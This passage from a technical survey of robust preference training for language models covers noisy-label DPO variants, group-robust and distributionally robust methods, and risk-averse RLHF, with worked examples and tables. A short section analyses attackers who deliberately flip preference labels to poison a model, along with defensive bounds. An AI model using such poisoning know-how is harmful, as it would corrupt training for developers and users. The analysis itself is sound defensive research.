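| Reward model, none | 29.8% | 29.4% | 27.2–32.6% |
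| Reward model, 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.0–27.8% |
| Reward model, 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0–24.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, none | 43.8% | 44.9% | 40.3–43.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, 30% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 33.3–35.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, 60% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 28.0–29.0% |

The paper's text claims that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level when a reward model was the judge, but at 30% noise it came last for all three values of ρ. It led clearly only at 60% noise, where most labels are wrong and it is safest to learn nothing from them. A developer who knew the noise was that high could do better by reversing every label.

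In a second experiment, a language model wrote scoring rules for deciding which mothers a health program in India should phone first. With 30% of preferences flipped, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons, against 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 45.0% for DPO. With no flips, DPO-PRO won only 35.3%. Nothing in the method explains why adding noise would nearly double its win rate, so the results may reflect variation between runs more than robustness.

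### When the errors follow a pattern

Cho and colleagues also flipped labels based on response length, so that the data favored shorter responses. The results differed greatly from those with random flips.

| Share flipped by length | DPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| 30% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 44.9% |

With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. DPO's scores do not fall steadily as more labels are flipped, so differences of two or three points here may be due to chance, but a seven-point gap is harder to attribute to chance.

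The formula for Dr. DPO suggests an explanation. Random flips are spread evenly, so correct labels remain the majority in any group of similar pairs, but length-based flips are concentrated. If the better response is the longer one in half of all pairs, and all the flips fall on those, an overall flip rate of 40% means that 80% of the labels in that half are wrong. "Shorter is better" is also an easy rule for a model to learn. Once the model has learned it, the wrong labels have a low loss and the correct ones a high loss, so Dr. DPO gives the correct ones less weight and the model becomes still more confident in the rule. Tracking the weights of short and long responses during training would show whether this happened.

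Debiased DPO would still have this problem even if the developer knew the overall flip rate exactly. If people prefer the longer response 95% of the time, but 80% of the labels on these pairs are flipped, only 23% of the labels will favor the longer response. With an overall flip rate of ε = 0.4, the correction gives (0.23 − 0.4)/0.2, or −85%, so training would push the model's preference for the shorter response toward 100%. The correction needs the right flip rate for each kind of pair, and a developer who knew those rates could fix the labels.

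Cho and colleagues' method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs with fragile preferences instead of pairs with high losses. To find them, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch, and identifies the pairs whose margins fall most. It degraded more gradually than Dr. DPO under length-based flips, but at 40% flips it scored 52.0%, the same as DPO. GAPO's weights are also only a weak signal of wrong labels. In a test with 20% random flips, most labels were correct even in the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs, where 30% were wrong, compared with 17% in the highest-weighted fifth.

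Wu and colleagues tested patterned errors in rankings by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. They measured Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the model's ranking of the test responses matches the reference ranking, 0 when the two are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

| Model and training rankings | Ordinary listwise | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, clean | 0.288 | 0.276 | 0.284 |
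| Qwen3-0.6B, all corrupted | 0.119 | 0.154 | 0.116 |
| Qwen3-8B, clean | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-8B, all corrupted | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The robust loss recovered a small part of the performance lost to corruption, and only with the smaller ρ. The theory doesn't explain this gain, because ρ = 0.05 allows for a 5% chance that each ranking is wrong, and here every ranking was wrong. Two pairwise methods that do raise the weight of high-loss cases, as DRO usually does, scored between −0.056 and 0.031 on fully corrupted data, below ordinary DPO on both models.

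Wu and colleagues also had the model generate new responses during training and used a reward model to rank them. Ranking four responses at a time was no better than comparing two until they added the robust loss. With that loss, the larger model's replies beat the dataset's preferred responses in 28.9% of GPT-4's comparisons, up from 23.8% without it. The best ρ was 0.02 for the small model and 0.05 for the large one, so developers would need some clean data to choose it. The paper's theorems are about how quickly training approaches the lowest robust loss for a simple class of models, and do not bound how far the result is from people's true preferences.

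### Deliberate corruption

Someone who wants to change a model's behavior can choose which labels to alter, so the errors will follow a pattern. Developers then need a guarantee that holds for any change to a limited share κ of the labels. A basic guarantee applies when the loss on every comparison lies between 0 and M. Altering a share κ of the labels then changes any model's average loss by at most κM. The model with the lowest average loss on the altered data therefore has an average loss on the true labels within 2κM of the best possible, because the changes can lower its measured loss by at most κM and raise the best model's by at most κM. With κ = 1% and M = 4, the gap is at most 0.08.

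The DPO loss has no upper limit, so this argument does not cover it unless the developer caps the loss on each pair. CompassDPO similarly applies a soft reduction to the highest 30% of losses in each batch, but its cap moves with the batch, so it provides no fixed M. Capping can also reduce the influence of correct labels, because a correct label on a hard case can have a high loss too.

More data does not shrink the 2κM term, and no algorithm can remove it entirely. If an attacker reverses every label on a topic that makes up 1% of a dataset, the result is identical to an honest dataset from people who hold the opposite view on that topic. A method that uses only the labels must treat both datasets the same way, so it will either learn the attacker's labels in the first case or override real preferences in the second.

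The bound also applies only to the average over all comparisons, so it gives no protection if an attacker reverses the labels on one rare and dangerous kind of request. Preventing such an attack requires information beyond the labels, such as comparisons that trusted people have checked, or records of who labeled what, which let a developer limit any one annotator's influence on a topic.

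## From 2024: users who differ from the people who gave the feedback

A comparison that contradicts most of the data may be a mistake, or it may come from someone who wants something different. The methods in the previous section mostly treat such comparisons as errors. Other researchers in 2024 assumed that users differ, and looked for training methods that would still serve people who are rare in the data or missing from it.

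### Two groups and one model

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer long explanations and 20% prefer short answers. Everyone gives their preferred kind a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each kind half the time, β is 0.5, and the model has no information about who is asking. By the Bradley-Terry formula, majority annotators choose the long explanation in 88% of comparisons and minority annotators in 12%, which averages to 73% across all annotators. A single reward model trained on these comparisons learns a reward gap of about 0.99 between the two kinds, and the trained model gives long explanations 88% of the time.

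Worst-group training instead maximizes the reward of whichever group is doing worse. Here the trained policy gives each kind of response half the time. The last two rows of the table add a third kind of response, a short summary followed by the details, which both groups value at 1.5. The reference policy then gives each kind a third of the time.

| Responses and training | Long | Short | Summary first | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average over users |
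|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds, single reward model | 88% | 12% | – | 1.76 | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Two kinds, worst group | 50% | 50% | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three kinds, single reward model | 51% | 6% | 42% | 1.66 | 0.76 | 1.48 |
| Three kinds, worst group | 21% | 21% | 58% | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |

When the groups want opposite things, worst-group training substantially lowers the average user's reward. The size of the minority makes no difference to the training, so even a group of 1% would get short answers half the time. When a good compromise exists, the minority gains 0.53 and the average user loses only 0.19. A model that knew which group was asking could do better still, giving each group its preferred kind of answer 98% of the time, for a reward of 1.96.

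### Max-min training

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-group rule to RLHF without requiring data on who belongs to which group. The developer chooses the number of groups and needs to know which annotator made each comparison. Training has three steps.

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to that annotator's choices.
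2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of its own annotators, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Train the language model with PPO. At each iteration, find the group with the lowest average reward under its own reward model, and update the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

They motivate this with what they call an impossibility result, a lower bound on how much worse a model trained on a single reward serves a group than a model trained for that group alone. The bound rises as the group gets smaller and as its preferences become more distinctive. Max-min training does not remove this gap. In the two-response example, it gives both groups 1.00, compared with the 1.96 each would get from its own model.

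Step 3 also compares scores from different reward models, but the human comparisons used to train a reward model do not determine its zero point. If the minority's reward model in the two-response example scored everything 1 point lower, max-min training would give short answers 75% of the time instead of 50%. Developers have to choose a way to put the groups' scores on a common scale, and the outcome depends on that choice.

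In a first experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue movie reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive text and a minority of 20% preferred short text. Training with a single reward model made the text positive but left it long, while max-min training made it both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so this resembles the case where a good compromise exists.

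The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from pairs of groups with different preferences. The assignment step sorted all users correctly after four rounds. A single reward model trained on ten times as many users from one group as from the other predicted only 42% of the smaller group's preferences, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's. Each cell lists the larger group first.

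| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The smaller group does much worse in the last row. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the max-min reward models from an even split of users, so the fairer comparison is with the middle row, which max-min beats by 1 to 8 points. The test had 50 prompts, so each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. Max-min is ahead in all six comparisons, which is some evidence for max-min training, but much of its lead over the last row may come from balanced data.

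### Group robust preference optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, build the worst-group rule into DPO. They assume that developers know each annotator's group, and they add it to the prompt as text. With L_g for the average DPO loss on group g's comparisons, the objective is

minimize over π: max over g of L_g(π)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws a comparison, multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by exp(η · loss · N/N_g), and rescales the weights to sum to one. N is the total number of comparisons, N_g is the number from group g, and η sets how fast the weights change. The factor N/N_g compensates for drawing less often from small groups. The algorithm then updates the model with the comparison's gradient, multiplied by the group's weight and by N/N_g. If two groups start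 with equal weights and have average losses of 0.4 and 0.7, then with η = 0.01 the second group's weight reaches about 82% after 500 steps.

Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate the method to GRPO, which also stands for group relative policy optimization, a different algorithm from the same year. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes that algorithm as sampling several responses to one prompt and comparing each one's reward with their average, so its groups consist of responses rather than people.

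Because the prompt names the group, the model can give each group different answers. If it could fit every group's preferences perfectly, ordinary DPO would already reach the lowest possible loss for each group, and the worst-group objective would bring no improvement. That objective matters when the model is too limited to fit every group well at once, or when it learns some groups' preferences more slowly than others'.

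A group can also have the largest loss without being neglected. If members of one group split evenly on every comparison, no model can get their loss below 0.69, while a group whose members agree 95% of the time can have a loss as low as 0.20. Worst-group training would concentrate on the divided group even though its loss could fall no further, and the objective would not change if the other group's loss tripled to 0.60. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest that group could reach would avoid this, but developers would have to estimate that minimum.

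Ramesh and colleagues report that their method considerably improved results for the worst-off groups on a dataset of opinions from around the world, and narrowed the differences between groups. They acknowledge that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they also consider a compromise between it and the ordinary objective.

### When nobody knows the groups

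Future users may not fit any group in the data. Xu and colleagues therefore define the uncertainty set by distance. With P₀ for the distribution of the training data and l(z; θ) for the DPO loss on a comparison z, they

minimize over θ: max over P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[l(z; θ)]

A comparison z consists of a prompt, two responses and a label, so any of these can become more or less common. For each of the two distances D studied, an approximation replaces the inner maximum, which is too hard to compute during training.

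KL DPO uses the KL divergence, so the worst distribution weights each comparison in proportion to exp(loss/τ), where a smaller τ allows a larger shift. The method computes these weights and trains on the weighted loss. If two comparisons have losses of 0.69 and 0.79, the second gets 1.1 times the weight of the first with τ = 1 and 2.7 times with τ = 0.1. The experiments on the larger models used values of τ as low as 0.005, at which the formula gives the second comparison 485 million times the weight of the first. Training would then depend almost entirely on the comparison with the highest loss.

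Wasserstein DPO uses a transport distance, so the worst distribution may include comparisons that resemble the training data without appearing in it. Suppose each comparison moves by a small distance. Its loss then rises by at most about that distance times the size of the loss gradient with respect to the comparison. If the root mean square distance is at most ρ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average rise, and the approximate objective becomes

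DPO loss + ρ · √(average of ‖∇_z l(z; θ)‖²)

The penalty discourages models whose loss changes sharply with small changes in the input. The theory behind it assumes that ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Ordinary sampling error is about this size, or 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons. But a real difference between annotators and users does not shrink when developers collect more data from the same annotators.

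Xu and colleagues prove that, for both methods, the fitted parameters approach the ideal robust ones at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for DPO. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data, rather than 4. They attribute the slower rate to the difficulty of analyzing the robust loss, and leave open whether a better proof could improve it. The theorem covers log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. It also requires every distribution in the uncertainty set to have enough variety to determine all the weights.

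The constants are large. For a model with 100 features, parameters with a norm of at most 1, β = 0.1 and the best variety the assumptions allow, the Wasserstein bound requires about 2.7 billion comparisons to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the fitted parameters are within a distance of 1 of the ideal ones. The ideal parameters are only those with the lowest worst-case loss for the chosen ρ. They protect new users if those users' preferences fall within the set, and the theorem gives no reason to think they do.

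*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation distance, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. It mainly addresses new mixes of prompts, and it makes reward model training, the later policy training and DPO robust. For each batch, the algorithm finds the weights that give the highest loss within a distance limit ρ, then takes a training step on the weighted loss. In a batch of 100 comparisons with ρ = 0.1, the comparison with the highest loss goes from 1% of the weight to 11%, and the ten with the lowest losses drop to zero.

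Like KL DPO, this method only reweights existing cases. During policy training, it shifts weight to the prompts where the model's reward after the KL penalty is lowest. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant that can differ for each prompt, so some of those prompts may rank low only because of that constant.

Mandal and colleagues prove that their algorithms reach nearly the lowest worst-case loss for linear reward models and nearly the best worst-case result for log-linear policies. The required batch size grows with 1/ε² for the reward model and 1/ε⁴ for the policy, where ε is the remaining error. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on two other datasets. Robust training raised the reward model's accuracy on average, most clearly on reasoning, and improved the trained policies.

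KL DPO and the total-variation method give more weight to comparisons that the model gets wrong, whereas Dr. DPO gives them less. Which approach is better depends on whether those comparisons mostly reflect neglected preferences or labeling errors.

### Tests with a different reward

Xu and colleagues created shifts by training on one reward and evaluating on another. In the smallest test, they trained GPT-2 on preferences for text that expressed mostly fear and a little anger, then shifted the evaluation toward anger. DPO's score fell sharply, while both robust methods stayed fairly level and outscored it. They also trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, as scored by a reward model. They evaluated it on five measures, three of which they had not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

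The main comparison used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the reward model's overall score and tested on a public leaderboard of instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and knowledge. At 8 billion parameters, computing limits meant that only KL DPO could be compared, and instruction following rose from 62% to 75%. These benchmarks measure skills, so they don't show whether the model would suit people with different preferences.

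A later paper casts doubt on the size of the gain. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO on preferences from the same reward model and tested it on the same leaderboard.

| Training | Instruction following | Hard mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Xu and colleagues | 62% | 3% | 44% |
| KL DPO (τ = 0.01), Xu and colleagues | 75% | 22% | 36% |
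| DPO, Jian and Yang | 75.4% | 19.5% | 38.0% |

Their ordinary DPO did about as well as KL DPO. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained their models differently, but Xu and colleagues' DPO model may simply have been weak. But at 3 billion parameters, KL DPO scored 74% on instruction following, well above the 55% and 61.5% that the two papers report for DPO.

### Labels, prompts and group weights together

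Jian and Yang's method splits the uncertainty set into three parts, each with its own radius.

For labels, it uses the loss from Wu and colleagues' listwise method with two responses. The training target is then a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ) in favor of the response labeled as preferred, which means 95% confidence in the label when ρ is 0.05 and no preference when ρ is one half or more.

For prompts, the method uses several gradient steps to find a small change in the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, that raises the loss. It then trains on the changed prompt with the responses held fixed. This covers small changes in wording better than new topics. For groups, it lets the weights differ from the groups' shares of the training data by at most a chosen radius, measured in total variation distance. If the shares are 80% and 20% and the radius is 0.1,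 the smaller group's weight can rise to 30%. A large enough radius gives Ramesh and colleagues' worst-group rule.

Jian and Yang prove the same n^(−1/4) rate, but n is the number of comparisons from the smallest group. If a dataset of 100,000 comparisons includes only 100 from that group, the bound uses n = 100.

They tested each part separately on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They formed six groups by clustering the texts, so the groups do not represent different kinds of people. The table shows accuracy on held-out preferences for the worst group when one or all of the parts shift.

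| Training | No shift | Group shares | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 77.8% | 76.2% | 77.0% | 78.2% | 76.4% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.1% | 78.9% | 82.2% | 81.5% | 78.8% |
| Robust to group weights only | 77.3% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 79.2% | 76.1% |
| Robust to prompts only | 83.8% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Robust to labels only | 78.3% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 76.1% |
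| Robust to all three | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 82.3% | 79.9% |

The full method does best in four of the five columns, but the part meant for a given shift isn't always the one that helps most against it. Robustness to prompts helped more against a shift in preferences than robustness to labels did, and more against a shift in group shares than robustness to group weights did. It also raised accuracy by 6 points with no shift. Changing the prompts slightly during training may help simply by stopping a small model from memorizing its data. Adjusting the group weights alone barely improved on DPO, even for the worst group.

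On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, Wasserstein DPO had lower average accuracy than DPO in all five conditions, and the full method again had the highest. Debiased DPO did best, as expected, when Jian and Yang flipped labels at random. Their own method did best at the higher flip rates when they flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps.

### Choosing the radius, and what it costs

Every method here protects against changes up to some radius. The training data cannot determine that radius, because it depends on people who are not in the data. The two-group example shows what a developer gives up at each radius. The table assumes two kinds of response and a limit on how far the group weights may move from 80% and 20%.

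| Radius | Worst-case weights | Long explanations | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average if shares stay 80–20 | Average if shares become 20–80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80–20 | 88% | 1.76 | 0.24 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 70–30 | 78% | 1.56 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 60–40 | 65% | 1.30 | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 0.3 or more | 50–50 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Robustness at a radius of 0.3 lowers the average by 0.45 if the groups' shares of users stay the same and raises it by 0.45 if they reverse. A developer who cares only about the average should use it only if a reversal is at least as likely as no change. One who thinks that no group should do very badly has a reason to use it even if the shares never change.

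The required radius depends on how rare the group is and how distance is measured. To include a distribution in which a group grows from 20% of users to half, the set needs a total variation radius of 0.3 or a KL radius of 0.22. If the group starts at 1%, the required radii are 0.49 and 1.61. Without known groups, a set that large also contains distributions that put the extra weight on mislabeled comparisons instead. Wasserstein distances are even harder to interpret, because someone has to define how far apart two texts are.

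Developers could hold out the feedback from one region or one year, train on the rest at several radii, and keep the radius that does best on the held-out feedback. This bases the radius on observed differences between people, but it helps only if future users differ in similar ways. If developers can collect even a modest number of comparisons from the new users, training on those may be better than guarding against every possible change.

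### Is there a trilemma?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these difficulties are unavoidable. According to their "alignment trilemma", no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse human values, withstand attacks and shifts, and remain computationally feasible. They claim to prove that representing a global population closely while staying highly robust takes a number of operations that grows as 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context.

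The paper gives definitions, an "informal trilemma statement" and a discussion of each pair of goals, but it contains no formal theorem or proof and does not derive the 2^d bound. Its limitations section refers to "complexity sketches" and says that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources required.

The definitions don't support the conclusion either. Sahoo and colleagues call a policy representative if the developer's estimate of its average value to people is accurate to within ε. In the two-group example, the first policy would count as representative if the developer knew its average was 1.45, although the minority gets only 0.24. Sahoo and colleagues also say global representation requires 10 to 100 million samples, but estimating an average can take far fewer. If each person's value lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that about 18,400 randomly chosen people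 are enough to estimate a given policy's average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the population.

The paper's definition of robustness requires the average value to stay above some minimum under most perturbations, but it does not specify the minimum. If the minimum is low enough, every policy counts as robust, and a random survey with ordinary training meets all three definitions. The informal statement would need further conditions to be true.

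The weaker claim that these goals often conflict in practice is more plausible, and developers should state which one they have relaxed, as Sahoo and colleagues recommend. For example, suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators belong to a small group, and worst-group training raises that group's weight from 1% to 50%. Each of the ten then has 5% of the total influence on the model instead of 0.1%, so an attacker who recruited five of them would control a quarter of it.

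## From 2024: training on the worst outcomes instead of the average

The methods in the previous section protect against new mixes of users and prompts. But a model can also fail with familiar users and prompts, because each reply is sampled at random and some replies are much worse than others. A limit on average harm still allows some very harmful replies. In 2024, researchers began replacing the average in the training objective with measures that depend mainly on the worst cases.

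### Learning from the lowest scores

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes risk-averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), which dates from 2024. RA-RLHF aims to maximize CVaR, which here is the average reward over the worst share α of replies. Unlike Safe RLHF, it needs only one reward model. In each training round, the language model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the replies. PPO then updates the language model on only the lowest-scoring replies, with the usual KL penalty.

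Training only on the worst replies from the start is risky. The standard formula for the gradient of CVaR weights each selected reply by how far its reward falls below the cutoff, so every update makes bad replies less likely but doesn't directly make any good reply more likely. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the model on positive or non-toxic text, so that it already gives some good replies. They also begin with the whole batch and gradually narrow it to the worst replies. With α = 0.4, 100 rounds and 100 replies per round, training might use every reply for 30 rounds, then drop about one more each round until only the worst 40 remain at round 95.

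The effect of α is easiest to see for a single prompt. Suppose the objective is the CVaR of the reward minus the usual KL penalty. The best policy then multiplies each reference probability by

exp(−max(0, t − r(x, y)) / (αβ))

and rescales the results to sum to one. The cutoff t is the reward below which the worst share α of the new policy's replies begins. The table applies this to the ibuprofen example with β = 1.

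| α | A (explains the risk) | B (only says to see a doctor) | C (claims any dose is fine) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 56.2% | 41.3% | 2.5% | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 21.2% | 0.5% | 1.78 |
| 0.2 | 33.3% | 66.6% | 0.07% | 1.33 |

With α = 0.5, the cutoff is 2, the highest reward, and the result is the same as ordinary training with β cut in half. With α = 0.2, the cutoff falls to 1. Response C almost disappears, which makes the model safer. But A and B now both reach the cutoff, so training no longer favors A, and the two return to their original ratio of one to two, which makes the model less helpful. Ignoring rewards above the cutoff also protects slightly against overrated replies. If the reward model mistakenly scored C at 3, C's share with α = 0.2 would be 25%, compared with 34% after ordinary training.

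### Tests on sentiment and toxicity

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue the openings of movie reviews in a positive tone. They also trained it to continue Wikipedia comments and passages from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings, without toxic language. The table shows average scores for the openings that were hardest to continue well, with standard deviations over three training runs. Higher scores are better.

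| Model | Movie reviews | Wikipedia comments | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

RA-RLHF did best on all three tasks. Its lead is clear for toxicity but could be due to chance for the movie reviews, where scores varied a lot between runs. RA-RLHF also did better on the reviews in a single run on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, scoring −1.11 against −1.51.

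RA-RLHF also earned a higher average reward than ordinary RLHF over all prompts. We wouldn't expect this if caution about bad cases were the only difference, because ordinary RLHF already aims for the highest average. RA-RLHF may have moved the model further from the reference policy, as happens with α = 0.5 in the ibuprofen example. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for RLHF. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both the average reward and the perplexity. Comparing the two methods at the same distance from the reference policy would show how much of the gain comes from selecting the worst replies.

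The scores are also a weak test of protection against rare harm, because they average over replies to difficult openings. A model that handled these openings well but produced something terrible once in a thousand replies would still score well. Such a reply would also be rare in training, since a batch of 128 has only a 12% chance of containing one, and the values of α in these experiments, 0.2 to 0.4, cover a large part of the batch.

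The classifier also scores replies only on sentiment. In one published example, the opening of a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the RA-RLHF model continues by calling the acting fantastic. This continuation gets a high sentiment score but makes little sense in the review.

### One model with an adjustable risk level

RA-RLHF produces a model for one value of α. Operators of different services might want different values, and training a separate model for each would take a lot of compute. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed risk-conditioned fine-tuning, which trains one model that takes α as an input. The operator can then change α without retraining.

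The model has a few extra sets of parameters, and a small network computes how to mix them for each α. In the main version, these sets change the model's attention layers, which control how tokens influence each other, and increase its parameter count by about 1%. Writing the risk level into the prompt worked less well.

A second network predicts the cutoff t for each prompt and risk level. Training raises the cutoff when fewer than a share α of sampled replies fall below it and lowers it when more do. This replaces RA-RLHF's ranking of replies within a batch, which compares replies to different prompts and so tends to select difficult prompts. Liu and colleagues define the worst replies relative to other replies to the same prompt, so a difficult prompt gets no extra weight.

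They prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the model bring no further gain, though a better model may exist. They also prove that a model within ε of the best result at each α used in training is within ε + 2Lh of the best result at every α in between. The term h is the largest gap between neighboring training values of α, and L bounds how fast results can change with α.

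There is a problem with the objective itself. It applies CVaR to the reward after the KL penalty, which for a reply y is

G(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Under the closed-form solution of ordinary RLHF, G is the same for every reply to a prompt. In the ibuprofen example with β = 1, it is 1.37 for A, B and C. The CVaR of a constant is that constant, so this policy's CVaR equals its average G at every α. No other policy can do better at any risk level, because a CVaR of G can't exceed the average of G, and ordinary RLHF already maximizes that average. The adjustment therefore wouldn't change the result for a model that could learn the ordinary RLHF policy exactly. Any differences between models trained at different risk levels must come from limits of the models or of the training. Applying CVaR to the reward alone and subtracting the KL penalty afterwards, as in the earlier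 table, would avoid this problem.

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the values in between. The next table shows some of the results for safety, scored by a cost model, and for the sentiment of movie reviews. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
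|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF, a separate model for each test level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Risk-conditioned | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single adjustable model nearly matched the separately trained ones. But on the safety task, the fixed model trained at α = 0.1 nearly matched them too, and it beat the α = 0.9 model even on the worst 80% of replies. The toxicity results were similar, so making the model less cautious offered little benefit on either task. Only the sentiment task showed a real trade-off, and scores there varied by 0.2 or more between runs.

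Gemma 4, an independent language model, also rated the replies. It rated the separately trained models' replies safer than the adjustable model's in 52% to 56% of comparisons, which supports the claim that the two approaches perform about equally well.

Choosing α remains an open problem. Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure in other fields that use CVaR, where people rely on regulation or try several values. Someone could also deliberately make an adjustable model less cautious. Liu and colleagues recommend that services in medicine, law and emergency response restrict users to a tested range of α and record each choice.

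### Risk at each token

A language model writes one token at a time, and a reply can turn harmful partway through. In *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that static risk measures, which are applied once to the complete reply, ignore this. Their method uses nested risk measures, which apply a measure such as CVaR at each token to the value of what may follow, then carry the result back to the previous token.

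Static and nested CVaR can give very different numbers. Suppose a model starts with a risky opening 10% of the time, and 10% of replies with that opening are harmful, with a harm score of 100. All other replies score 0, so 1% of replies are harmful. With α = 10%, the static CVaR averages the worst tenth of all replies and gives 10. The nested CVaR first averages the worst tenth of continuations after each opening, which gives the risky opening a value of 100. It then averages the worst tenth of openings, which are all risky, and gives 100. The nested result is higher because taking the worst tenth at both steps singles out the 1% of replies that are harmful.

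This compounding grows quickly with length. A CVaR with level α at a single token protects against any continuation becoming up to 1/α times as likely, so over n tokens the factor can reach (1/α)ⁿ. With a mild-looking α of 0.9, some 100-token replies could become about 38,000 times as likely. A developer therefore can't use the same α for tokens as for whole replies, and a nested score does not correspond to any fixed share of the worst replies.

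Annotators score complete replies, so there is no direct measure of how good half a reply is. Zhang and colleagues get around this in the same way as DPO, by expressing the missing values through token probabilities. Their method, Ra-DPO, trains on comparisons with the loss

−log σ(m + β · D(y_w) − β · D(y_l))

where m is the usual DPO margin between the preferred reply y_w and the rejected one y_l. The new term adds up a measure of drift over the tokens of a reply:

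D(y) = sum over positions t of Φ[ log(π_ref(z | x, y₁…y_(t−1)) / π(z | x, y₁…y_(t−1))) ]

At each position, z is a possible next token drawn from the reference policy, and Φ is the risk measure. Ra-DPO uses CVaR or the exponential measure for Φ, which can give unusual tokens more weight than an average would. If Φ were the average, each term would be a KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions.

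In this loss, "risk" means drift from the reference policy, which Zhang and colleagues want to limit because it can damage a model's reasoning. The loss does not measure how harmful a reply is beyond what the comparisons already contain, and if the reference policy sometimes gives dangerous advice, staying close to it does not make that advice safer. The signs in this basic form of the loss are also odd, because training can lower the loss by increasing drift along the preferred reply as well as by reducing it along the rejected one.

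In December 2025, the same researchers extended the approach to harm in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li et al., 2025). Their method, risk-aware stepwise alignment (RSA), uses separate reward and cost functions, as Safe RLHF does, but applies a nested risk measure to both. It first aligns the model with the reward, then adjusts it to keep the cost within a limit. The researchers report that RSA suppresses rare, severely harmful replies while keeping the model helpful.

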